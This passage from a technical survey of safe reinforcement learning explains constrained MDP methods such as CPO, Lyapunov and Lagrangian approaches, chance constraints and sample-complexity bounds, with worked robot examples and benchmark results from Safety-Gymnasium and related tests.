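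Such steps are hard to avoid in practice. In the paper's grid test, runs last up to 200 steps, a pit costs 10 and the cost limit is 20. Even if the current policy never entered a pit, the theorem would allow a change of only 0.000025 per update. At that rate, completely replacing one action with another would take at least 40,000 updates.

The Lyapunov method requires the first policy to be close to the best one only to guarantee optimality, not to prove feasibility. Satija and colleagues' theory does not require this closeness at all, which they count as an advantage. Their theorems guarantee that reward never falls and that it converges, but the final policy may be suboptimal by an unknown amount. They also assume that every policy would eventually visit every state in a random, non-repeating pattern, and they acknowledge that their experiments do not match this assumption.

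In a 12 × 12 grid test with 20 random seeds, the method stayed within the limit better than the Lyapunov method but obtained somewhat less reward. It exceeded the limit early in training because the first policy was random. On three simulated robot tasks, it stayed within the limit for most of training in all but one case. In that case, some runs ended with a good, safe policy, while others became stuck in unsafe behaviour.

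### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use one condition for the whole policy instead of one for each state. The method, CPO, is designed for neural networks. It relies on an exact formula for how the expected cost changes between an old policy π and a new policy π′:

C(π′) = C(π) + E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ).

The advantage A(s, a) is the extra expected cost if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows π, compared with following π from s onwards. The average is over the actions of π′ and over the states that π′ visits, with later visits discounted.

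This formula can't be used directly, because the robot has not yet driven under the new policy and has no record of where it would go. CPO therefore averages over the states that the old policy visited. It looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the limit. It also limits the average KL divergence between the policies to δ. (KL divergence is a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.)

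In the two-junction example, ignoring discounting, the predicted cost is 4 plus 3 times the sum of the probabilities of taking each fast road. The prediction is exact because the robot reaches both junctions whatever it does. CPO would reject taking both fast roads, and a series of updates could approach the best policy by taking the fast road more often at the first junction and less often at the second.

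The prediction can be wrong when the new policy visits different places from the old one. Suppose the robot usually takes a main road that uses 2 units, but on 1 per cent of runs it takes an alley, where it drives carefully and uses 1 unit. Driving fast in the alley would use 20. A new policy that always takes the alley and drives fast there would therefore use 20 units, but the prediction is only about 1.2, because the old policy rarely visited the alley and so fast driving there has little weight.

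The limit on KL divergence prevents such a sudden change. With a limit of 0.01 on the choice of route, the probability of taking the alley can rise from 1 per cent to at most about 2.7 per cent in one update. The robot can then collect data on the alley before it goes there more often.

### How much violation the bound allows

The worst-case violation depends on how much the two policies' state visits can differ. If the total variation distance between their action distributions averages D, their discounted visit distributions differ by at most 2γD/(1 − γ), summed over states. Let ε_C be the largest absolute value, across states, of the new policy's average advantage. The error in the overall average advantage is then at most 2γDε_C/(1 − γ). The formula for the expected cost divides this by another 1 − γ, so the error in the expected cost is at most 2γDε_C/(1 − γ)².

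A standard inequality implies that D is at most √(δ/2) when the average KL divergence is at most δ. Substituting this gives the bound that Achiam and colleagues prove:

violation ≤ √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 1, the bound is about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, no policy's total discounted cost can exceed 100, so the bound gives no protection. At γ = 0.9 the bound is about 12.7, which is still more than the largest possible total of 10.

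Guaranteeing a violation of at most 1 at γ = 0.99 with the same ε_C would require a δ of about 0.000000005. This calculation overstates the problem somewhat, because ε_C also shrinks as the policies become more alike. But ε_C is a maximum over all states, while δ limits only an average, so a policy can still change a lot in states it rarely visits.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* claims to guarantee constraint satisfaction throughout training. This holds for an idealised update whose predicted cost includes a penalty for changing the policy. Achiam and colleagues found that this penalty would make the steps too small to be practical, so CPO instead limits the policy change to δ and has only the weaker bound on constraint violation. CPO also replaces the reward and cost predictions with linear approximations estimated from samples. If the policy becomes infeasible and no permitted update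 can satisfy the approximate cost limit, a recovery step reduces cost and ignores reward.

Despite the weak bound, CPO kept the average cost close to the limit on all five of Achiam and colleagues' simulated tasks. In three of them, a point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid each had to run in a circle while staying within a narrower safe area. In the other two, the point mass and the four-legged robot had to collect apples while avoiding bombs. Most of the runs used a stricter cost that included the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon, which gave the algorithm a safety margin.

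A Lagrangian method usually met the safety limit by the end of training but sometimes exceeded it along the way. On one task, the constraint cost rose sharply when a four-legged robot learned to run, because the multiplier could not increase fast enough. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept a point mass safe but could greatly reduce its reward.

### States from which safety is still possible

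All of these methods limit only average cost, but for some hazards the designer may want to limit the probability of ever reaching them. Chow and colleagues show how to do this with an expectation constraint. They add a flag to the state that records whether the robot has already entered a hazardous area, and count a cost of 1 only for the first entry. The expected cost is then the probability of entering the area. McMahan treats chance constraints in much the same way.

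When no risk is acceptable, reachability methods compute the states from which the robot can still avoid the hazard. For example, a robot driving towards a ledge at 4 cells per step, which can reduce its speed by 1 before each move, travels at least 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 more cells before it stops. If the ledge is 5 cells away, no policy can prevent the robot from falling.

Dynamic programming can find all the safe states. It starts with every state outside the hazard and repeatedly removes those in which every action might lead to the hazard or to a state already removed. When the states are listed in a table, this takes polynomial time, since each pass except the last removes at least one state.

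In each round, feasible policy iteration finds the safe region, which is the set of states from which the current policy never reaches the hazard. Inside this region, it chooses the action with the best expected reward among those that cannot lead outside. Outside the region, it chooses actions to avoid the hazard, or at least delay it, regardless of reward.

The new policy never leaves the old policy's safe region, so the region cannot shrink. The old policy's actions remain available inside it, so the expected reward cannot fall. For a finite problem with a known model and discounted rewards, the usual argument for policy iteration then shows that the method ends with the largest possible safe region and the best policy inside it.

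The score outside the region must depend on how soon a fall occurs. Suppose the robot could stay safe by circling between two streets, but its current policy drives off a ledge from both. The probability of a fall is then 1 from either street, so turning from one into the other does not immediately lower it. An algorithm that used only this probability might therefore never find the safe loop. Scoring a fall N steps away as γᴺ solves the problem, because turning into the other street delays the fall and lowers the score.

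The safety guarantee covers only runs that start inside the current region. It also requires the state to contain everything relevant to the hazard, such as the charge level if the hazard is an empty battery.

### Linear systems with limits

The safe region can be easier to describe when the next state is a linear function of the current state and action. Suppose a self-balancing robot's tilt x grows by half at each step, and its motor adds a correction u between −1 and 1. The next tilt is then x′ = 1.5x + u. Let the cost of a step be u² + (x′)².

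Without the limit on u, the minimum cost would be a single quadratic function of x, and the best correction would be proportional to the tilt. With the limit and one step to go, the minimum cost is

1.125x² if |x| ≤ 4/3, and 1 + (1.5|x| − 1)² otherwise.

In the second case the motor is at its limit. The function has three quadratic pieces, one in the middle and one on each side. With two steps to go it has five.

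Dynamic programming can therefore store a formula for each piece instead of a grid of values. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially in larger systems, because each limit may or may not restrict the best action at each step. Four limits over ten steps allow up to 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about a trillion, though many may never occur. Approximate methods use fewer pieces.

An approximate value function W can still prove that a policy is safe and stable. For this robot, it is enough to find a policy and a range of tilts |x| ≤ k in which the correction never exceeds the motor's limit and

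W(x) ≥ u² + (x′)² + W(x′),

where W is a positive multiple of x². The value of W then falls at every step until the robot is upright, so the tilt never leaves the range. W is a Lyapunov function in the original sense from control theory, and it does not have to equal the true minimum cost.

For example, the correction u = −x halves the tilt at each step, and W(x) = 2x² satisfies the inequality. The motor can make this correction whenever |x| ≤ 1, so the policy is safe and stable from any such tilt. The robot can recover from any tilt below 2 by using the motor's full strength when necessary. At a tilt of 2, the full correction only keeps the tilt constant. The simple policy is therefore easy to prove safe and stable, but only over half of the recoverable range.

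### The price in final reward

Requiring safety during optimisation can also prevent an algorithm from reaching the best policy. In the two-junction example, both the Lyapunov method with equal allowances and the backward method with small steps lead towards a policy that takes each fast road half the time. That policy earns 6 more than the original policy, while the best policy earns 8 more.

To improve further, the robot would have to use the fast road more at the first junction and less at the second. The first change alone would break the limit, and the second alone would reduce the reward. An algorithm that changes one state at a time and never accepts an unsafe policy or a loss of reward therefore cannot improve the policy. CPO can make both changes at once because it adds their costs together, but its prediction may be wrong when the changes affect where the robot goes.

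A designer could let the reward fall temporarily, or use a safe method first and then solve for the best policy in a simulator. The second option requires an accurate model. Without one, the robot has to learn which actions are dangerous. Satija and colleagues point out that it cannot be completely safe while learning this unless it starts with some knowledge of its surroundings.

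## Data requirements when the environment is unknown

Most of the planning algorithms discussed so far assume that the robot knows how often the bridge is closed. If it has to learn this from data, the designer needs to know how many samples are enough to determine a good, safe policy, and whether a computer can then find that policy in a reasonable time. Under limits on expected cost, the results on both questions are encouraging, at least when the states fit in a table. Under chance constraints, a moderate number of samples can be enough, but finding the policy may still be NP-hard.

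### Sampling any state and action

In the simplest setting, the learner has a generative model, which is a simulator that samples a next state for any given state and action. The learner can sample from the same state repeatedly without first having to reach it. This removes the problem of exploration, so the number of samples needed depends only on how hard it is to estimate the environment well enough.

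Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, draw the same number of samples for every state-action pair and treat the observed frequencies as the transition probabilities. They then run a Lagrangian search on this estimated model and return a random mixture of the policies from all rounds.

Suppose each step's reward and cost lie between 0 and 1, and the policy may lose ε of reward and exceed the limit on expected cost by ε. The number of samples needed is then of order

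SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. (This and the later bounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors.) For a robot with 20 places and 4 actions, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 8 million samples, or 100,000 for each state and action. Problems without any constraint have a lower bound of the same order, so a limit that the policy may slightly exceed adds almost nothing to the data requirement. Further constraints add little too, since the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of their number.

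The proof is difficult mainly because the algorithm chooses and evaluates its policies using the same samples, so it may favour policies that sampling errors make look better than they are. Vaswani and colleagues restrict the multiplier to a fixed grid and add a tiny random amount to each reward, which makes one action clearly the best in every state. They can then bound the errors for every policy that the search might produce.

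The computation is also polynomial, though the proven number of rounds is of order 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε⁴), or 100 million for this robot.

### Why an exact limit needs more data

If the policy may not exceed the limit at all, the bound becomes

SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²),

where ζ is the safety margin of the lowest-cost policy. With ζ = 1, the robot needs 800 million samples, 100 times as many as before. With ζ = 0.1 it needs 80 billion.

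A small example shows why the margin matters. Suppose the robot's best job uses 10 units of charge on average, exactly the limit, and its only alternative earns nothing. If the estimates of average use may be wrong by 0.05 units, the robot has to plan with a limit of 9.95 to be safe. If the alternative uses 5 units, the robot can meet the lower limit by doing the job 99 per cent of the time, and loses 1 per cent of the reward. If the alternative uses 9.9 units, the robot can do the job only half the time and loses half the reward.

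Lowering the limit by Δ can reduce the reward by up to λΔ, where λ is the optimal Lagrange multiplier and can be as large as 1/((1 − γ)ζ). To lose no more than ε, the designer has to keep Δ below about ε(1 − γ)ζ, and the estimates of cost must be at least that accurate. For the robot with ζ = 1, they must be accurate to within 0.01 instead of 0.1. Replacing ε with ε(1 − γ)ζ in the first bound gives the second.

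Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do substantially better on every problem. When the objective is average reward per step, the strict bound in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) also grows with 1/(ε²ζ²), so halving the margin quadruples the data required.

"Zero violation" in these theorems refers only to the expected cost of the mixture, and it holds with high probability over the samples.

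### Large problems with linear structure

Both bounds grow with the number of states, so they are of little use for the robot with 21 billion states. In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025) give a bound that depends on the number of features, d, instead of the number of states. They assume that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all weighted sums of d known features of the state and action, and that the weights for the transition probabilities depend only on the next state.

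This assumption is much stronger than assuming that some weighted sum of the features fits the optimal values. It implies that applying the Bellman recursion to any function gives a weighted sum of the features, which guarantees a property that Le and colleagues had to assume for their fitted methods.

The learner then samples only roughly d state-action pairs, chosen so that their features represent all the others well. The number of samples is of order d²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) when small violations are acceptable and d²/((1 − γ)⁶ε²ζ²) when they are not. With 51 features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the first bound is about 2.6 billion. The table-based bound for 21 billion states and 4 actions would be about 9 × 10¹⁵.

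The first bound is within a factor of 1/(1 − γ) of the lower bound for unconstrained linear problems. Liu, Yang and Vaswani conjecture that the second bound's dependence on d, ε and ζ is the best possible. Their theorem assumes a procedure that finds the representative pairs, and that procedure may be hard to run when there are billions of pairs to choose from.

### Learning without a simulator

A robot on real roads can sample the hill road only by driving to it. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, show that this restriction need not increase the data requirement much. For runs of H steps, their algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/ε² runs if small constraint violations are allowed and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if none are. The first bound matches the lower bound for unconstrained problems. The second has the same form as the lower bound of Vaswani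 and colleagues, with H in place of 1/(1 − γ), although that lower bound is for discounted problems with a generative model.

With 20 places, 4 actions, ten-step runs and ε = 0.1, the first bound is 8 million runs. A robot making one run a day would need about 22,000 years. Accepting an error of ε = 1, a tenth of the largest possible reward, would reduce the bound to 80,000 runs.

The algorithm explores optimistically, overestimating the reward and underestimating the cost of actions it has rarely tried, so it may exceed the limit while it learns. Liu, Li and Yang bound the violation during learning, but they sum the differences between each policy's expected cost and the limit, and count only a positive total. With a limit of 10, a policy with an expected cost of 8 can therefore cancel out one with an expected cost of 12. This is a weak form of safety if high-cost runs cause damage that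 low-cost runs cannot undo.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) aim to keep expected cost within the limit in every run, for robots with continuous states. Their method requires more prior knowledge, in the form of a rough model with a known error bound and at least one policy that stays inside the limit by some margin under every model the bound allows.

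Finding the best policy that is safe under every plausible model is generally intractable. Vignola and colleagues draw a finite number of models at random and require the policy to be safe, with a small margin, in all of them. The guarantee holds only if at least one of these models is close to the truth, and the number of models needed can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. With an error bound of 2 in their units and 95 per cent confidence, part of their formula alone gives about 9,000 models for four variables and 1.4 billion for ten. They report that far fewer are enough in practice.

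### A table of failure probabilities

Chance constraints add a statistical problem because a designer who estimates one policy's failure rate by running it many times learns little about other policies. A robot that can be in 20 places, with 4 actions available in each, has about 10¹² deterministic stationary policies, and many more if its actions may depend on the remaining budget.

Chenbei Lu and Hongyu Yi address this in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*. They add the remaining budget b to the state, much as McMahan does for chance constraints in a known model. For a given policy, let q(s, b, t) be the probability that the budget will run out if the robot is in state s at step t with b left. Then

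q(s, b, t) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) q(s′, b − w, t + 1),

where a is the policy's action and w is its cost. At the end, q is 1 if the budget has run out and 0 otherwise. To keep the table finite, the method rounds the initial budget down and each cost up, and sets aside an allowance for costs after the last step. A run that breaks the true limit therefore always fails the rounded test as well.

For example, suppose the robot has 3 units of charge and two trips to make. Each trip uses 1 unit, or 2 if there is a diversion, which happens with probability 0.2. After a normal first trip the robot has 2 units left and cannot fail. After a diversion it has 1 unit left and fails if the second trip is also diverted. The overall probability of failure is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the plan satisfies a 5 per cent limit.

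When the robot has to estimate the chance of a diversion, the method uses the worst value consistent with the data. For 80 state-action pairs with two possible outcomes each and 95 per cent confidence overall, Lu and Yi's formula allows a true probability of up to about 0.27 if the diversion occurs in a fifth of 1,000 samples. The pessimistic failure rate is then about 7.5 per cent, so the method cannot certify the plan. With 20,000 samples, the upper bound on the probability falls to about 0.217 and the pessimistic failure rate to 4.7 per cent, which is within the limit.

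The same samples can certify every policy because the ranges describe the environment, not any particular policy. With 95 per cent probability, all 80 ranges contain the true probabilities, and the pessimistic failure rate is then at least the true one for every policy, including one the designer selects after seeing the data.

### The cost of certifying a failure rate

The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose pessimistic failure rate is slightly below the permitted rate. With high probability, the policy it returns satisfies the original chance constraint. Its reward is within ε of the best policy that passes the rounded test with a margin of ρ, meaning that its failure rate is at least ρ below the permitted rate. The number of samples needed is of order

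SA [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ].

Both terms come from the same argument. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities add up over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. With n samples per state-action pair, the estimated probability of any event in a run is off by at most about √(1/((1 − γ)n)). Keeping this error below ρ gives the second term. The resulting error in total reward can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times as large, which gives the first term.

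For the robot with 20 places and 4 actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, each term is 8 million, so the total is 16 million samples. Halving ρ raises the total to 40 million. An earlier bound, from a 2025 paper by Yi, Lu and Wu, gives about 160 billion for the same values.

Lu and Yi also prove a lower bound of the same order. For the second term, they construct problems in which one action in each state is safer than the others by a small amount, proportional to (1 − γ)ρ per step. To return a safe policy, a learner has to identify the safer action in almost every state, and each sample provides very little information about which one it is.

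The bounds for chance constraints and for strict limits on expected cost use different benchmarks. The fact that ε and ρ appear in separate terms here, while ε and ζ are multiplied together above, therefore does not imply that chance constraints need less data. The strict bound for expected cost compares the policy with the best feasible one, whereas the chance-constrained bound compares it only with policies that have some margin, which can be much worse. In the earlier example with three remote districts, the best policy uses the whole 5 per cent allowance and earns 0.22, but the best policy with a margin of 1 percentage point earns only 0.18.

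Rounding can exclude good policies in the same way. If the robot's best route often uses nearly all of its budget, that route may fail the rounded test no matter how much data the robot has.

### Assumptions about successors and planning

The upper bound assumes that each action can lead to only a few next states, and that this number does not grow with the size of the problem. The assumption is reasonable for a robot that drives from one street to the next, but not for one whose next delivery could be anywhere in the city.

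The theorem also assumes a planning oracle, a procedure that finds a nearly optimal policy among those that pass the pessimistic test. Lu and Yi do not claim that the oracle runs in polynomial time, and their knapsack reduction shows that exact planning cannot be done in polynomial time unless P equals NP. McMahan's polynomial-time method for relaxed chance constraints cannot be used directly as the oracle, because the oracle must satisfy the pessimistic limits exactly.

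Checking a single policy is much easier. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and a limit of 5 on total discounted cost, the rounding in the theorem gives about 6,400 budget levels and 95 steps. For 20 places, the table has about 12 million entries, which a computer can fill in quickly. But a policy can choose any of four actions at each entry, so there are far too many possible policies to check each one.

### Tests on a synthetic problem and a power grid

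The experiments avoid this difficulty by using short lists of policies. In the synthetic problem, the learner chooses between a safe and a risky action in each of eight states, which gives 256 stationary deterministic policies. The permitted failure rate is 13 per cent. Lu and Yi ran 150 trials for each sample size. With 1,000 samples per state-action pair, the algorithm never returned a policy. With 2,000 it returned one in 30 trials, and with 5,000 or more it returned one in every trial. Every policy it returned was safe. With 8 million samples per pair, the average reward was 4.400, compared with 4.404 for the best safe policy on the list.

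The second test uses the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard model of a small electricity network. A battery can charge, discharge or stay idle, and the probability that the discounted total of line overloads exceeds a threshold must be at most 15 per cent. There are 176 states, 5 actions and 145 candidate policies. With 1,000 or fewer samples per state-action pair, the algorithm never returned a policy. With 1,500 to 3,500, almost every trial returned the same cautious policy. With 5,000 samples per pair (4.4 million in total), all 60 trials found the best safe candidate. All 599 policies returned across the sample sizes were safe.

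As a baseline, Lu and Yi tested a method that limits expected cost tightly enough that, by Markov's inequality, the chance constraint must hold. It earned 3.91 on the synthetic problem, about 11 per cent less than the new method. On the power grid, it needed at least 20,000 samples per pair to return any policy, but its eventual reward was only about 0.2 per cent lower than the new method's. This baseline is fairly weak, because Markov's inequality is a crude way to enforce a chance constraint. The results support the claims about safety and data, but not those about planning, since a computer can easily check 145 or 256 policies one by one.

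The paper also gives a method for randomised policies that needs no estimated model or planning oracle. It improves a policy in small steps using sampled runs, then tests one candidate on fresh runs and rejects it if its estimated failure rate plus an error allowance exceeds the limit. The theory guarantees only that the search gets close to a point where small changes no longer help, which may be far from the best policy.

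On the synthetic problem, training took 168 million runs and the final test took 602,267. The estimated failure rate in the test was 12.6 per cent, or 12.8 per cent with the allowance, so the candidate passed. It earned 4.30, compared with 4.51 for the best randomised policy found by a separate numerical search.

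## Experiments and field use

Lu and Yi could measure how much reward their method lost on the synthetic problem because the problem was small enough for a separate search to find the best policy. Few experiments in safe reinforcement learning allow this. Planning researchers can often compute the optimum, but researchers who train neural networks usually have to compare methods with one another. An organisation that deploys a system can usually compare it only with the one it replaced.

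### Flight routes and integer programmes

Planning researchers often write constrained problems as shortest-path problems, in which an agent must reach a goal at the lowest expected cost while keeping its expected use of other resources within limits. For example, an airline may want the route that burns the least fuel, but the aircraft must arrive within a time window and can spend only a limited time in bad weather.

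*Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Schmalz and Trevizan) gives a toy example with three ways to get from A to B.

| Move | Money | Fuel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Medium | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fast | 5 | 9 | 2 |

The aim is to spend as little money as possible while using at most 5 units each of fuel and time. The best randomised policy uses the slow move with probability 0.6 and the fast move with probability 0.4. On average it costs 2.6 and uses 4.2 units of fuel and 5 of time, but every journey breaks one of the limits. The only feasible deterministic policy is the medium move, which costs 7. Many users would still prefer it, and aviation rules may not permit a randomised policy.

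Dolgov and Durfee's method for finding the best deterministic policy is an integer programme. It adds a variable that is either 0 or 1 for each action in each state to the linear programme over occupancy measures. At most one of these variables per state may be 1, and the expected number of times the policy takes an action in a state may be at most M times the variable for that action. M must be at least the expected number of times the best policy takes any action in any state.

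With discounting, a suitable M is easy to find, but in a shortest-path problem it can be very large. Suppose a robot has to pass through 20 places in a row, and each move succeeds half the time and otherwise sends it back to the start. On average, the robot sets out from the start about a million times. If M is a million, a solver that treats 0.000001 as zero would let the policy take a forbidden action once per run on average.

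Schmalz and Trevizan raise M until the solver finds a feasible policy, then use that policy's cost to calculate a safe value for M. If the policy costs 50 and every action costs at least 1, the best policy takes at most 50 actions on average, so M = 50 is enough for a final run. If no policy is feasible, the procedure never stops. Some solvers accept the rule "at most one action per state" directly, which makes M unnecessary.

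In *An anytime algorithm for constrained stochastic shortest path problems with deterministic policies* (2023), Hong and Williams first solve an easier, relaxed version of the problem, then use the solution to guide a search for the best deterministic policy. According to Schmalz and Trevizan, this method works well on many problems but fails when the constraints are hard to satisfy together, because the relaxed problem is then a poor guide.

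The toy problem shows how this can happen. The best multipliers in the Lagrangian relaxation are 0.8 per unit of time and zero for fuel. With these multipliers, the slow and fast moves both score 6.6, while the medium move, the only feasible one, scores 10.2 (lower is better). This hardly matters with three moves, but in a large problem a huge number of infeasible policies could score better than the best feasible one.

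Schmalz and Trevizan's algorithm solves the integer programme on a small part of the problem and adds states only when the current policy might reach them. On problems whose limits were hard to satisfy together, it did better than every other planner they tested, and it was competitive on the rest. The difficulty of finding a deterministic policy varied a lot with the type of problem, which is consistent with the hardness proofs.

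### Dynamic programming against linear programming

When randomisation is allowed, exact methods can handle much more. *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2025) presents CARL, an algorithm that combines the Lagrangian method with dynamic programming. For each set of Lagrange multipliers, CARL solves an unconstrained problem by heuristic search, which updates values only for states that look promising, based on a lower bound on the cost of reaching the goal from each state. CARL then adjusts the multipliers and repeats.

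Because Lagrange multipliers alone do not break ties between actions, CARL keeps all the tied actions and calculates their probabilities at the end. In the toy problem, it would keep the slow and fast moves, and the time limit would set their probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4.

CARL solved 1,264 of 1,290 benchmark problems, or 98 per cent. The best earlier methods, which solve a series of growing linear programmes, solved 808. On the sets of problems that every algorithm solved completely, CARL was on average 10 times as fast as the strongest competing algorithm. Its policies are optimal up to a numerical tolerance, so the comparison concerns only computation. The result agrees with the Lyapunov grid-world test, in which the linear programme was also the slowest method.

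This is good evidence that dynamic programming is practical for constrained problems, but only those that limit expected cost and allow randomised policies. Polynomial-time algorithms already existed for these problems.

A ban on randomisation often reduces performance less than the toy problem suggests. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) measures the loss for agents that cannot observe their state directly. In the rocksample test problem, deterministic policies came within 1 per cent of the randomised ones for at least 80 per cent of starting beliefs about the state. In a 4 × 3 navigation problem, the loss was larger with a limit of five steps than with no step limit, because the budget could block the way to the goal in the short run, whereas an agent with unlimited time could take a longer path and lose little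 by it.

The papers that introduced the polynomial-time approximation schemes contain no test at a comparable scale. McMahan reports none for his 2024 scheme, nor does *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs*, and the speed test by McMahan and Zhu had only one state. Designers who need deterministic policies therefore have to rely on integer programming and heuristic search, which have no polynomial-time guarantee.

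### Braking before an obstacle

Neural-network methods can also be compared with a known optimum if the task is simple enough. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, use a car approaching a fixed obstacle. The state is the car's distance and speed, and the action is how hard it brakes. The cost penalises speed, braking effort and sudden changes in braking. The car must never reach the obstacle. Dynamic programming gives the lowest possible cost from each starting state.

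CCPO computes two directions in which to change the policy, one that improves task performance and one that reduces risk. If the directions conflict, it removes the part of each that works against the other, then adds the two, weighted to be equally large. With exact gradients and small enough steps, each such update provably increases reward and reduces risk.

Hao and colleagues tested five methods from the same 15 starting states after 1,600 updates. CCPO stopped safely from all of them, at an average cost 1.05 per cent above the optimum. In a further evaluation, its cost was 1.42 per cent above the optimum on average and 4.90 per cent above it in the worst case. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), whose worst-case bound on violation is very weak, also stopped safely every time, but its average cost was 39.44 per cent above the optimum. Each of the other three methods failed to stop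 in time from at least one starting state.

CPO's result shows how far from optimal a safe policy can be. But the task has only two state variables and no randomness, so CCPO's small gap may not carry over to harder tasks.

### Simulated robots with a limit of 25

Most current papers use Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In velocity tasks, a robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost for going too fast. In navigation tasks, it earns reward for reaching goals or pressing buttons and incurs a cost for entering hazardous areas or hitting objects. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the average total cost per episode is usually limited to 25.

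In 2019 tests on an earlier collection, Safety Gym, simple Lagrangian methods did as well as more elaborate ones or better. Newer methods often improve on them, though sometimes only slightly. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compares its method with 11 others on nine tasks, with five training runs for each. The table gives the average return (total reward per episode) and average cost for CSPO, CPO and PPO-Lag, a standard Lagrangian method.

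| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lag | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 23.8 at cost 23.7 | 21.8 at cost 22.0 | 22.6 at cost 26.9 |
| CarGoal | 27.1 at cost 24.0 | 27.7 at cost 26.8 | 26.7 at cost 27.4 |
| PointButton | 10.2 at cost 24.4 | 9.1 at cost 24.1 | 7.0 at cost 25.0 |
| Ant | 3,232 at cost 24.5 | 3,134 at cost 24.3 | 3,056 at cost 19.6 |
| Humanoid | 6,497 at cost 18.0 | 6,415 at cost 25.5 | 6,213 at cost 18.3 |

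CSPO stays within the limit on all nine tasks, and on the four navigation tasks it has the highest return of any method that does so. Some of its leads are small compared with the uncertainty. In Belouadah and colleagues' own results for HalfCheetah, one of the velocity tasks, a method called FOCOPS earned 2,871 within the limit, 43 per cent more than CSPO's 2,008. This contradicts their claim that CSPO consistently achieves the best returns on the velocity tasks.

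### Within the limit on average

A policy can keep its mean cost below a budget of 25 and still exceed that budget in many episodes. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, measured how often this happens on a navigation task called CarGoal1, using 1,000 test episodes for each of five trained policies. A version of their method that limits only the mean cost had a mean of 24.4 but exceeded the budget in 36.4 per cent of episodes, and the mean cost in those episodes was 46.

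UCP limits the average excess, where the excess is the amount by which an episode's cost goes over the budget. With a budget of 25, an episode with a cost of 31 has an excess of 6, and one with a cost of 20 has an excess of 0. Because the excess cannot be negative, requiring an average of zero is equivalent to an almost-sure constraint that no episode exceeds the budget. In training, UCP allows a small positive average. Like Sauté RL, it includes the remaining budget in the state.

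| Version | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits excess, many budgets (UCP) | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% |
| Limits excess, one budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |
| Limits average, many budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% |
| Limits average, one budget | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% |
| Limits average, budget not in the state | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% |

The versions that handle many budgets train on random ones between 0 and 30, so one policy can serve any budget in that range. UCP earns about 10 per cent less reward than the best version that limits only the average, but exceeds the budget less than a third as often. The safest version trains for a single budget and earns 18 per cent less than the best. Even it exceeds the budget in about 7 of every 1,000 episodes, so no version strictly satisfies an almost-sure constraint.

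UCP matched or beat every rival on six velocity tasks and beat them all by a wide margin on 16 navigation tasks. Some of this advantage comes from UCP's network predicting the whole distribution of future reward and cost, which helps with any type of constraint. On the velocity tasks, Moghimi and Ávila Pires also chose the best of four budgets after training.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires found that, contrary to the theory, UCP did much better when it skipped the division by the discount factor in Sauté RL's budget update. They suggest this is because the benchmark counts undiscounted costs and because repeated division spreads the budget over a much wider range of values, which makes learning harder. They acknowledge that they have no theoretical analysis of the method.

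They also tried separate limits for three kinds of cost in a harder task, CarGoal2. The exact methods need a table that grows exponentially with the number of limits. A neural network needs only one extra input for each limit, but it loses the guarantee. With a budget of 15 for each kind of cost, the average return was 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45, compared with 12.5 at a cost of 17.2 for the version with a single limit. With all three budgets at zero, the policies still incurred an average total cost of 4.3.

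### Why learning oscillates near the limit

Lagrangian methods oscillate around the limit on these tasks too, partly because the multiplier falls once the policy is safe. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) adds a second multiplier that does not fall. During training, the method tries a few small random changes to each action. If one lowers the predicted violation, the method pulls the policy towards the changed action, and the pull gets stronger as long as it keeps finding such changes. The pull stops once the policy seems safe, but returns at full strength if the policy becomes unsafe again.

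Two versions of SGPC were compared with five other methods on eight tasks, with five training runs and 500 test episodes for each method. On HalfCheetah, where the safety cost limit was 25, a standard Lagrangian method had an average cost of 195, with a standard deviation of 389. One version of SGPC had no cost, but its reward was 2,658, compared with 3,322 for the Lagrangian method. On Hopper, where the limit was 5, another Lagrangian method had an average cost of 390, while SGPC averaged at most 0.5.

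SGPC can also be too cautious. On PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 5, one version had a reward of 18.7 at a cost of 1.8, while an improved Lagrangian method had a reward of 22.8 at a cost of 3.4, also within the limit.

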